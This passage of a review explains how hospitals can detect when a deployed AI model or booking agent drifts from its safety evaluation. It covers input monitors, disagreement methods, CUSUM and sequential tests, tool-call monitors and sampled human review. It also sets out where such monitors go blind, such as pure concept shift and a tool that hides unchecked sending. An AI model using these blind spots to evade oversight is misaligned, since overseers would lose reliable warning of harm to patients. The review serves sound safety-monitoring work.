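Some of the changes that the tests caught were harmless. One test detected a difference between the official training and test sets of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were alike. The sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right. To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest getting correct answers for the cases that the classifier rates most likely to be new, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. The hospital could ask a doctor to review the month's 20 most unusual referrals. This still requires some outcomes,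 but far fewer than checking every patient would.

### A real change in chest X-rays

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested similar methods on a real change, the COVID-19 pandemic. The data were 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a neural network checked each one for 14 conditions. A monitor compared 500 recent X-rays with 500 earlier ones, using both a compressed version of the images and the network's predictions. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, even though the network's AUROC hardly changed.

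Part of the delay came from the design. X-rays were drawn from 30-day blocks, with a 30-day gap between the old and new samples, and the process took longer when there were few patients. A much cruder measure showed a change sooner in the 24 American hospitals described earlier, where the share of patients with a sepsis alert had clearly risen by the second week after the first COVID-19 case.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking a model's performance is a poor way to detect drift. But the change that set off the monitor's alarm may not have harmed the network's performance. The AUROC can't show whether it did, because COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 conditions. The correct answers also came from a program that read the radiologists' reports, and the new disease could have affected that program too. The alarm was still correct for the purpose of deciding whether an old evaluation applies,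 since nobody had evaluated the network on patients with COVID-19.

The team also created artificial changes, this time with 4,000 X-rays in each sample. The monitor detected a change when they replaced 5% of the recent X-rays with those of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. The cause of this difference is unclear. The team first suspected that rare groups are easier to detect, but the results for inpatients and outpatients showed the opposite. When they added men, the monitor needed a 40% replacement, and with samples of 500 it detected nothing. Collecting 4,000 chest X-rays takes a large hospital days, but may take a small one months.

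### Detecting a change and detecting harm

A monitor of a model's inputs can correctly detect a change without showing whether the change is harmful. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two public networks that read chest X-rays. Each network turns an image into about 1,000 internal numbers, which its last layer combines into predictions. Some changes to those numbers have no effect on the last layer's output. The experiment made only changes of this kind, so every prediction stayed the same to 13 decimal places. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor of the predictions raised none.

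They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and compared 200 altered images with 200 originals from a separate set. The monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the monitor of the predictions in 52%. Neither raised more than two false alarms in 30 comparisons of unaltered images. The extra alarms could concern changes that make no difference to patients, so the higher rate isn't necessarily better.

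Monitoring the predictions also has limits. The average movement in predicted probabilities gave the best estimate of how much the Brier score worsened, with less than half the error of assuming average harm. But it estimated the fall in AUROC less accurately than that assumption did. A hospital that mainly needs to rank patients by risk may therefore need a different monitor from one that tells patients their risk. The two networks, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, also fell short of the performance Badea and colleagues had required in advance. In a follow-up with two better networks, the changes that left every prediction unchanged again triggered only the monitor of the internal numbers.

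### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods try to estimate harm without waiting for outcomes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the confidence that a model attaches to each answer. Suppose a model got 900 of 1,000 test cases right. The method finds the confidence level that 100 of those cases fall below, to match the 100 wrong answers. If 180 of the next 1,000 cases fall below the same level, it estimates that the model's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 82%. The estimate is right as long as the number of cases below that level still matches the number of wrong answers, even if they are not the same cases. On benchmarks of images and text, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

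The match fails when a model is confidently wrong. Garg and colleagues prove that some failures of this kind are unavoidable, because without outcomes nobody can calculate a model's accuracy on new data unless they assume enough about the change to determine P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome given the input.

Suppose a monitor at the hospital finds that flags have risen from 100 to 300 per 1,000 patients, and the hospital wants to estimate the delays. If the cause is a new clinic for older people, flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely as before to need an urgent slot, so 2% of the 700 unflagged patients will need one. If the cause is instead an outbreak of serious illness, which is label shift, the laboratory's test still flags 82% of urgent patients and 2.2% of the others. If u is the number of urgent patients per 1,000, then 0.82u + 0.022(1,000 − u) = 300, which makes u about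 350.

| | New clinic | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 patients | 300 | 300 |
| Urgent patients per 1,000 | 254 | 350 |
| Delays per 1,000 | 14 | 64 |

The hospital accepts up to 30 delays, so the same number of flags could accompany a result well within the limit or one more than twice the limit. More flags or a better statistical test wouldn't show which it was. Somebody would have to find out whether there was an outbreak.

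Another approach relies on disagreement between models. Several models that learned from the same data usually agree on cases like those they learned from, and disagree more on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this principle. It works in three steps:

1. The developer trains a model whose last layer holds a range of plausible weights instead of fixed ones, so that a program can draw many slightly different versions of it.
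2. On batches of the original data, the program records how often the most dissenting version disagrees with the model's main answer.
3. In use, the program calculates the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the original figures.

The team compared D3M with other methods on three changes known to harm accuracy. Two were moves between hospitals, one for a model that predicts heart disease and one for a model that detects cancer in images of lymph node tissue. The third was a set of photographs that researchers had collected to imitate an older set. The table gives the share of trials in which each method detected the change, with its false alarm rate set at 10%.

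| Method | Heart disease, 10 patients | 50 | Tissue, 10 images | 50 | Photographs, 10 images | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing predictions | 13% | 46% | 16% | 87% | 7% | 12% |
| Classifier that sorts old from new | 15% | 98% | 11% | 59% | 3% | 4% |
| Detectron (disagreement) | 24% | 82% | 97% | 96% | 37% | 83% |
| D3M (disagreement) | 38% | 69% | 89% | 99% | 40% | 74% |

Both disagreement methods detected the change in tissue slides with only 10 images, and they were the only ones in this table to do better than chance on the photographs. But the classifier did best with 50 heart patients, so no method was best on every dataset. D3M's 69% on heart disease is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, and a hospital would have only one run.

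D3M's main advantage may be that it raises fewer needless alarms. On records from general medical wards, a model trained on patients from before 2018 predicted deaths about as well in later years. D3M raised few alarms over that period, fewer than the comparison methods. When the team trained the model on adults up to age 52 and then added older patients, the model's accuracy fell and all the methods detected the change.

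Disagreement between versions of a model can't reveal an error they all share. If they all learned that a flag means an urgent patient, they will still agree after the laboratory changes its test and the flag no longer means that.

### The changes that no input monitor can detect

A monitor that uses only inputs can detect pure concept shift, in which P(Y|X) changes but P(X) doesn't, only by chance. Such a monitor applies a fixed calculation to a batch of inputs and raises an alarm if the result is too high. Because P(X) stays the same, the distribution of results does too, and an alarm is no more likely after the change than before it. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore flag 5% of such changes, however large the sample.

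If the agent chooses its actions from the same inputs in the same way, adding those actions, the agent's confidence, or its disagreement with other models to the monitor doesn't help either.

Suppose another hospital's booking tool saves each message to a patient as a draft, which a clerk checks and sends. After an update, the tool sends each message immediately. Every record, call and reply, including the tool's "message saved", still looks as it did during the safety evaluation, but patients now receive messages that nobody has checked.

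Now suppose the same hospital changes its date format from "2026-03-05" to "5 March 2026". A classifier could separate old records from new ones perfectly, and a test on the date field would raise an alarm within the first few patients. But a language model reads both formats easily, so the agent works as before. An input monitor would therefore flag this harmless change and miss the dangerous one.

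How much the argument matters in practice depends on how often concept shift is pure. If joint shifts are the norm in healthcare, as Butler and colleagues hold, most harmful changes there will leave some trace in the inputs. Whether a shift is pure also depends on which inputs the monitor sees. The laboratory's new blood test flags as many patients as the old one, but different ones. A monitor that also looked at patients' ages and other results might find that flags had become more common among people who seemed well. Counting the messages waiting for the clerk would likewise reveal the hidden sending of drafts. No monitor can catch every change from a fixed list of inputs, but choosing better inputs can help it catch more.

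A program can also create its own inputs. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to real tools on 16 MCP servers for up to 77 days. Because the requests never changed, any difference in the replies had to come from the tool or the researchers' measuring set-up. Seven tools drifted, although every server reported the same version number throughout. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its replies should change. Another three tools seemed to drift only because of the measuring set-up. Repeated requests would reveal a laboratory system that started to return different flags for the same stored sample, but not a booking tool that started to send drafts but still replied "message saved".

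### Fifty tests a day

Monitoring more signals raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the hospital monitors 50 signals, such as the share of flags, the average age and the number of calls to each tool, and tests each one daily with a false alarm rate of 5%. If the signals are independent and nothing has changed, the hospital would get at least one false alarm on 92% of days (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and an average of 2.5 a day. Staff would probably soon stop reading them.

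The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Each signal then has to pass a threshold of 0.05/50, or 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day falls to just under 5%. Rabanser and colleagues used the correction because it remains valid when the signals are related, although it is then stricter than necessary. It also covers only one day, so the hospital would still have a false alarm on about 18 days a year.

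The stricter threshold lowers recall. If a test catches a change 80% of the time with the 5% threshold, the same test on the same data catches it about 31% of the time with the 0.1% threshold. To get back to 80%, the hospital needs about 2.2 times as many patients, so a change that it could have found in 10 days takes 22 days to find.

A stricter threshold misses fewer additional changes when the changes are drastic. When Badea and colleagues tightened their threshold from 5% to 1%, the alarm rate based on internal numbers fell only from 97% to 90%, and the rate based on predictions fell from 52% to 42%. Kore and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the smaller changes their monitor found may have been chance.

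Testing fewer signals is often better than testing many and correcting for the number of tests. The hospital could test only the five signals most directly related to delays, each at 1%, and keep the same overall rate of false alarms. It could also check permissions and version numbers directly, without a statistical test.

### Evidence from agents' tool calls

There is little evidence on how well these methods work for agents, and the most detailed studies used simulations. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a monitor that combines three measures: the distance between an agent's current mix of tools and its original mix, the average riskiness of the tools it uses, and how many times agents pass a task on to other agents. In the main experiment, a program rather than a language model picked at random from six invented tools, and Fernandez changed the odds on a fixed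 schedule. Over 300 steps, the share of low-risk calls fell from 72% in the first 50 to 26% in the last 50. Every call was still allowed, so a filter that checked calls one at a time flagged none of them.

The monitor raised an alarm 206 steps after the change began, when most of it had already happened. Its score was 0.15 for the first 50 steps and 0.22 for the last 50, with the threshold at 0.20. The margin was so narrow that an agent whose normal behaviour varied a little more could have set off false alarms. When tasks passed through longer and longer chains of agents, detection took 80 steps. Fernandez also ran the monitor in two real tools, n8n, which automates workflows, and LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The change was again scripted in both, and in LangGraph a simple program stood in for the language model.

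Fernandez proves that a filter which checks each action separately can't determine whether the overall pattern of actions is still what somebody approved. A referral agent is supposed to send letters to specialists, but not 400 to the same specialist in an hour, and no single letter shows that this has happened. The proof doesn't apply to rules that count actions, such as a limit of 20 letters an hour, which are easier to set up than a statistical monitor.

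Fernandez also tried a monitor that compared the agent with its own recent history. As the change continued, the new behaviour became part of that history, so the monitor's score fell from a peak of 0.39 to 0.27 even though the agent had not returned to its earlier behaviour. A hospital that wants to know whether its safety evaluation still applies should therefore compare each week's behaviour with the behaviour recorded during the evaluation, rather than with the previous week's.

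*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows that a badly set threshold can make a monitor raise many false alarms. The paper simulated 17 agents at a financial institution, using random lists of 128 numbers in place of the agents' written reasoning. The monitor compared the average of 500 approved examples with the average of the latest 100. One common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 approved examples in half and measure how much the halves' averages differ. But an average of 100 examples is noisier than an average of 250, so the threshold was too low, and about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest-risk group set off an alarm. When the threshold was set using samples of 500 and 100, the monitor flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten unchanged ones. The alterations were large, so this result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch subtler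 changes.

Data from real agents suggest two difficulties that these simulations largely leave out. The first is that a few tools account for most calls. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 92% of its calls to four tools and the rest to dozens of others. An agent's most dangerous tools may be among those it rarely uses. If deletions rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of an agent's calls, they would add 0.006 to the PSI, well below the threshold of 0.016 in the hospital example. A hospital should count such calls separately or require approval for each one.

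The other difficulty is that an agent's actions vary a lot even when the agent hasn't changed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents answering the same question ten times took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes tracking the order of an agent's calls as well as their frequency, by counting the edits that would turn one sequence into another. A monitor that compares sequences has to allow for the normal variation, so the unchanged agent must be run many times on the same tasks before anyone can set a threshold.

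A customer can use similar tests to look for a change in the language model behind an agent, by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) developed this method and published a million answers from five models. Results have been mixed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried to detect when a provider had replaced a smaller model with a compressed version of itself. The test detected the replacement less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is the rate expected by chance at the usual threshold. It could also falsely indicate a difference when two providers ran the same model on different software. A compressed model that gives nearly the same answers may be harmless, but a customer can't assume it would pass the same safety evaluation.

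There is also no standard way yet to compare monitors of tool calls. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) notes that no public benchmark covers records of agents whose tools change during use. Methods from older business software track changes in the order of a mostly fixed set of steps, but agents' tools change often, as Liu and colleagues found when they tracked MCP servers. A monitor therefore has to detect when a new tool has replaced an old one, so that it doesn't count the drop in calls to the old tool as a change in the agent's behaviour.

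## How quickly do outcomes and repeated tests reveal a failure?

A monitor that uses only inputs and actions can't establish whether a laboratory flag still means what it meant during the safety evaluation. Patients' outcomes can establish this, but they arrive late and also depend on how staff responded to warnings.

### Four hospital systems after release

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation put them into routine use. System A predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and system B predicted sepsis. System C helped outpatient specialists reach a diagnosis, and system D used scans to predict harm within 30 days. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alarm thresholds during the study, so the causes of any decline lay outside the models. Each cell below gives three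 values, from before release, the first six months of use and the period after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In system A, the AUROC hardly changed in the first six months, but the predicted risks had already become unreliable, and they later got worse. If the slope of 0.71 and the reported intercept of −0.36 describe a single fitted line, about 65% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% needed intensive care, as did about 8% of those with a predicted risk of 5%. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

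Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than ranking. Systems A and B support this, but system D doesn't. It lost 0.03 of its AUROC in the first six months, when its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1, and it ended with the largest fall in AUROC of the four. A hospital should therefore track both calibration and ranking.

The study also examined telemetry, the data a system records while it runs, such as missing inputs and delays. The next table shows how strongly each indicator was associated with a falling calibration slope. Zero means no association, and a more negative number means a stronger one.

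| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Delayed data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing inputs were associated with the decline in all four systems, while the estimates for demographics were all compatible with no association. In systems A and B, the most commonly missing inputs were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not finished. A model without a recent blood pressure reading has less information to use, so missing inputs could plausibly have contributed directly to the decline.

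Telemetry has the advantage of being available at the moment of prediction. Outcomes took 1 to 3 days to arrive for system A, 3 to 14 days for B, 2 to 8 weeks for C and 7 to 30 days for D. The delay can also bias the count. Harm to a system D patient on day 7 can be recorded that day, but nobody can confirm that a patient stayed well for 30 days until day 30. A monitor that used each result as it arrived would therefore overestimate harm at first, so it should wait until every patient in a group has had the full 30 days.

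The evidence that telemetry gives early warning is still limited. Kopanitsa reports that telemetry changed before or alongside calibration, but doesn't report how long before, or how often it would have raised a false alarm. The data come from one organisation and four anonymised systems, so outsiders can't compare the results with other hospitals' experience of the same products. The associations also don't establish a cause, because a busier ward could have both more missing inputs and sicker patients for whom the predictions are wrong.

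*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that tracks the share of each model's inputs that are missing or out of range. Every night it also compares the previous month's inputs and predictions with those from the model's development, so a change that began yesterday affects only about a thirtieth of that month's data.

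Telemetry would not have helped the hypothetical hospital when its laboratory introduced the new blood test, because every flag would still have arrived on time and in the right format.

### Adding up small excesses

Suppose the hospital's agent handles 50 patients a week, and their outcomes arrive four weeks later. At the tested rate of 1.8%, the hospital expects 0.9 delays a week. After the laboratory's change, the expected number would be 3.4. An alarm set to go off at three or more delays in a week would do so by chance in about 6% of normal weeks, or about three times a year.

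Pooling the data and retesting it each week raises the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if the hospital runs it once. If the hospital repeats the test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from industrial quality control that accumulates evidence without this problem. It keeps a running total, S:

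S = max(0, previous S + x − target − slack)

x is the number of delays that week, and the target is the number expected. The slack keeps small excesses from accumulating, and is commonly set to about half the rise that the monitor should catch. With a target of 0.9 and a slack of 1.1, the hospital subtracts 2 each week. It raises an alarm when S reaches 3.

| Week of appointment | Delays | Sum before applying the minimum of 0 | S |
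|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 5 (new blood test) | 4 | 0 + 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 + 5 − 2 = 5 | 5, alarm |

The three delays in week 2 cause no alarm because a quiet week follows. With these settings, the hospital would get a false alarm about once in 280 weeks and need an average of 2.7 weeks of patients to detect the new blood test. A rise to 4%, just over the hospital's limit of 3%, would take nine or ten weeks to detect. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 would cut the false alarm rate by more than three quarters and add less than a week to the time needed to detect the new blood test.

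The hospital waits longer for outcomes than for evidence. It learns what happened to week 7's patients only in week 11. By then the agent has handled 350 patients since the laboratory's change, and about 24 of them have waited too long. At the old rate, about 6 would have.

Surgeons' results are often monitored patient by patient instead of weekly. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a running total. Each failure adds the logarithm of the bad failure rate divided by the acceptable one, and each success subtracts a smaller amount. If the failure is a delay, and the bad and acceptable rates are 6.8% and 1.8%, each delay adds 1.33 and each patient without a delay subtracts 0.05, so about 25 patients without a delay cancel out one delay.

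The false alarm rate used to set a threshold means little without a period of time. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* simulated factory sensors and set thresholds so that 1% of ten-hour runs without an attack would raise an alarm. In a larger set of runs, the actual rate was about 1.5%, which amounts to 3.6% a day, or roughly one false alarm a month in continuous use.

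A correct alarm does not identify the cause of the problem. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number rose to 136. The medical center had begun using the model on a much broader group of patients, which took it outside the conditions of its first year. The model had not decayed, since the number was still only 22 among the original group. A record of who was using the model, and for which patients, would have shown the change on the day it happened.

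### Tests that allow constant checking

A CUSUM that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that limits the chance of ever raising one, however often somebody checks the results. The test uses the original evaluation to calculate an upper bound that the true failure rate probably doesn't exceed. As outcomes arrive, it calculates a lower bound on the failure rate in use, with a formula that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

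For the invented hospital, the upper bound is about 2.8%. Adding the tolerance of 1.2 percentage points gives 4.0%, so the agent could exceed the hospital's 3% limit without setting off an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, which would suit the hospital better because it knows how many delays it will accept.

The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless changes. One experiment monitored a network that reads handwritten digits on images altered in several ways. Only shifting and distorting the digits consistently harmed the network's performance. This was arguably the mildest alteration to a human eye, so people who inspect new data by eye could easily worry about the wrong change.

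When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began, so a long good record delays detection, as does pooling new results with the original test results. If the laboratory changed its blood test after a year at the tested rate, the average wouldn't pass 3% until about 820 more patients arrived. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. This detects changes sooner but, like a CUSUM, eventually raises false alarms.

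*WATCH* uses a different method that resembles betting. It gives each new case a number, p, based on how badly the model's prediction missed compared with earlier cases. A low p means an unusually large miss. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and no betting strategy can be expected to make money. If the model gets worse, low values become more common, and a gambler who bets on them makes money.

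One of the bets multiplies the gambler's money by 1 − (p − 0.5). A p of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If every new case had a p of 0.1, one dollar would become more than 100 dollars after 14 cases. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 times its starting amount is at most 1%. The hospital can therefore check the total after every patient and raise an alarm if it reaches 100 dollars.

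*WATCH* compared the two approaches on public datasets about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. The figures are the average number of cases between a harmful change and the alarm.

| Test and false alarm limit | Medical spending | Bicycle hire | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WATCH*, 1% chance of ever raising one | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% chance of ever raising one | 537 | 603 | 803 |
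| *WATCH*, one per 20,000 cases on average | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas, one per 20,000 cases on average | 111 | 154 | 193 |

*WATCH* was three to five times faster than the older method under the stricter limit on false alarms, but the two were close on two of the three datasets under the looser limit. A hospital that can tolerate a rare false alarm could therefore use the older method with little disadvantage beyond the extra computing time.

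At 50 outcomes a week, delays of 102 to 193 cases would last two to four weeks, plus the wait for outcomes. The hospital would probably need longer because it learns only whether each patient waited too long. The models in these experiments predicted quantities, so every case showed the size of the error.

Both approaches need true outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to systems whose outcomes never arrive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* objects that methods that use no labels rely on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. Kopanitsa's results strengthen this objection, since calibration often failed first.

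### When acting on a warning changes the outcome

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would fall ill without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the illnesses. Only 20 patients then fall ill, so the model's precision appears to be 20% instead of 40%. If a better treatment prevented three-quarters of the illnesses, the apparent precision would drop to 10%, and a CUSUM could raise an alarm because care had improved. The same could happen to the hospital's agent if early appointments kept patients from becoming seriously ill, because their urgent slots would then look unnecessary in the record.

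A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant, for whom a model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a chance below 10%. The patient dies without it, and the prediction is recorded as correct. A monitor based on outcomes would not detect a problem with such a model.

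One remedy for the first problem is to judge the model only on patients who received no extra treatment. But most of those patients have low predicted risks, so their overall results can't be compared with everyone's. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) compares outcomes over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. If 30% of those with a predicted risk of 30% used to fall ill and 45% do now, calibration has changed. Feng and colleagues prove that this comparison is valid if treatment decisions depend only on recorded information, such as the prediction, or if unrecorded reasons for treatment bias the comparison by the same amount at all times.

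Both conditions can fail in practice. A nurse who thinks a patient looks ill may ask for treatment without recording why, which violates the first condition. If staff begin to rely more on such impressions just as the model starts to fail, the second condition is violated too. In a simulation of that case, the monitor's chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%.

The method also works less well when staff trust the model too much. If they treat 95 of every 100 flagged patients, only five go untreated. A rise in risk from 40% to 60% would increase the expected number of illnesses among those five from two to three, which is impossible to distinguish from chance. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, excessive trust considerably delayed detection when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, but made little difference when the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally.

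A more reliable remedy, which Feng and colleagues mention for cases where it is ethical, is to withhold the model's recommendation for a few randomly chosen patients. If the hospital did this for 10 of the 100 flagged patients and nobody treated them, four would fall ill instead of two, and the hospital would have ten outcomes unaltered by treatment. Staff could still treat any patient who seemed unwell, which would reduce both the harm and the amount of information. This might be acceptable for a mild condition such as nausea after surgery, but it is hard to defend for sepsis.

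Kopanitsa recommends relying on telemetry first, because it shows missing inputs and delays before treatment can affect the outcome. However, telemetry doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. Yan and colleagues describe separating a successful treatment from a wrong prediction as an open research question.

### When serious failures are rare

The hospital's delays are common enough to count. Other failures, such as sending a patient's records to a stranger, should be much rarer. If an agent has a chance p of a serious failure in each run, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. So 3,000 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

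Such a test is a poor baseline for detecting a rise. Suppose the agent had no failures in 3,000 test runs, and the hospital watches its next 3,000 runs, which takes 60 weeks. If the failure rate hadn't changed, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either group of runs. The chance that four failures would all occur in the second group is 1 in 16, or 6%, and for five it is 1 in 32, or 3%. The hospital would therefore need five serious failures before the count alone showed a rise at the usual 5% threshold.

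If the true failure rate rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would expect three failures in 60 weeks and would have only about an 18% chance of five or more. Knowing the old rate exactly would help, but if that rate were 1 in 1,000, the hospital would still need about 10,000 runs, or nearly four years, for an 84% chance of detecting that it had doubled.

Several hospitals that use the same agent could pool their data. A hundred hospitals of this size would complete 5,000 runs a week. Davis and colleagues suggest collaborative monitoring for small organisations, whose own results are often too noisy to reveal drift. Pooling would help detect a change that affects every hospital, such as a vendor's update. But if only one hospital's laboratory introduced a new blood test, the effect on the pooled results would be a hundredth of the effect on that hospital's own results.

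A hospital shouldn't wait for statistical proof when a failure is serious. One set of records sent to the wrong address is reason enough to investigate, and investigators may find a changed tool or permission that explains the error. But the harm has already happened by then, so the hospital also needs evidence that accumulates faster.

### Sampled human review

A person can judge a letter or a log on the day the agent produces it, which removes most of the wait for outcomes. Random sampling is still inefficient for rare failures. If 3 of 3,000 runs fail, a reviewer who reads 100 runs chosen at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one failure.

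Choosing risky runs to review can work much better than choosing at random. Suppose that 150 of the 3,000 runs involve sending records outside the hospital, and that all three failures are among them. A reviewer who reads 100 of those 150 will find two failures on average. However, this method requires knowing where the failures will be. An agent working under changed conditions may fail where nobody expected, so some of the sample should remain random.

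An automatic reviewer can reduce the number of human judgements needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* has a second model judge many cases and uses a few human judgements to correct for its errors. Suppose a language model judges 4% of 1,500 letters to be faulty. On another 100 letters, a nurse finds six faulty and the model finds four. The method adds this difference of two percentage points to the 4%, giving an estimate of 6%. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the automatic reviewer is biased.

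The gain was modest in a test with a language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, the monitor received one true answer and 15 unlabelled questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, or step 530 when it used only the true answers. With the strongest automatic reviewer, the alarm came at about step 450. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a lower allowance would have lengthened the delays.

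Human review can also drift. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked eight professionals at two British hospital groups to accept or reject the findings of AI tools that read chest X-rays. Each reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one site and rose at the other, although nobody had updated the tools. Luis and colleagues, several of whom work for the company behind the monitoring service, suggest that the reviewers had begun to trust the AI too readily. The study didn't assess whether the AI's findings were correct, so it can't rule out that the reviewers had learned to recognise when the AI was right. A hospital could check which explanation fits by occasionally inserting letters with known mistakes and counting how many the nurse catches.

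### Counting near misses

A near miss is a mistake that is caught before it does harm. In the earlier example, the nurse catches 36 of the 40 serious mistakes in every 1,000 letters. If the agent starts making twice as many serious mistakes and she still catches the same share, near misses rise from 36 to 72 and harmful mistakes from four to eight.

The hospital could detect this doubling much sooner by counting near misses. To have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital would need about 250 letters (five weeks' work) if it counted near misses, but about 2,250 letters (45 weeks' work) if it counted only the mistakes that reached patients. It would also know about near misses immediately, without waiting for patients to come to harm.

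But the number of near misses depends on the nurse as well as the agent. If she starts reading only one letter in ten, she will catch fewer mistakes, and a manager who looked only at that number would conclude that the agent had improved. The hospital should therefore record how many letters she reads and calculate the rate of near misses among those.

Near misses are useful warnings only if they have the same causes as serious failures. Misspelling a drug's name may have nothing to do with sending a letter to the wrong person. A blocked attempt to send records to an unapproved address is a much better warning, because only the block prevented harm.

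### Repeating the safety evaluation

The hospital could also rerun its original evaluation on a schedule or after each known change. A rerun can include dangerous situations that rarely occur in normal use, without exposing real patients to them. The correct answers are also known from the start.

Retesting on a schedule catches changes that nobody reported, but if the hospital retests every 13 weeks, a change at a random time goes untested for an average of six and a half weeks. In that time, the new blood test would cause about 22 delays. Retesting after each change is faster, but only for changes that the hospital hears about. Using both covers more cases but takes more staff time.

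The test environment can also go out of date, which is a more basic problem. The hospital's 1,000 past cases contain flags from the old blood test. If the hospital reran these cases after the laboratory's change, the agent would again cause about 18 delays and pass, while 68 real patients in every 1,000 waited too long. The copy of the record system could also contain an old version of the booking tool, or still block an action that the live system now allows. Rerunning an outdated test shows whether the agent has changed, for instance because the vendor has replaced the model, but not whether the live environment has.

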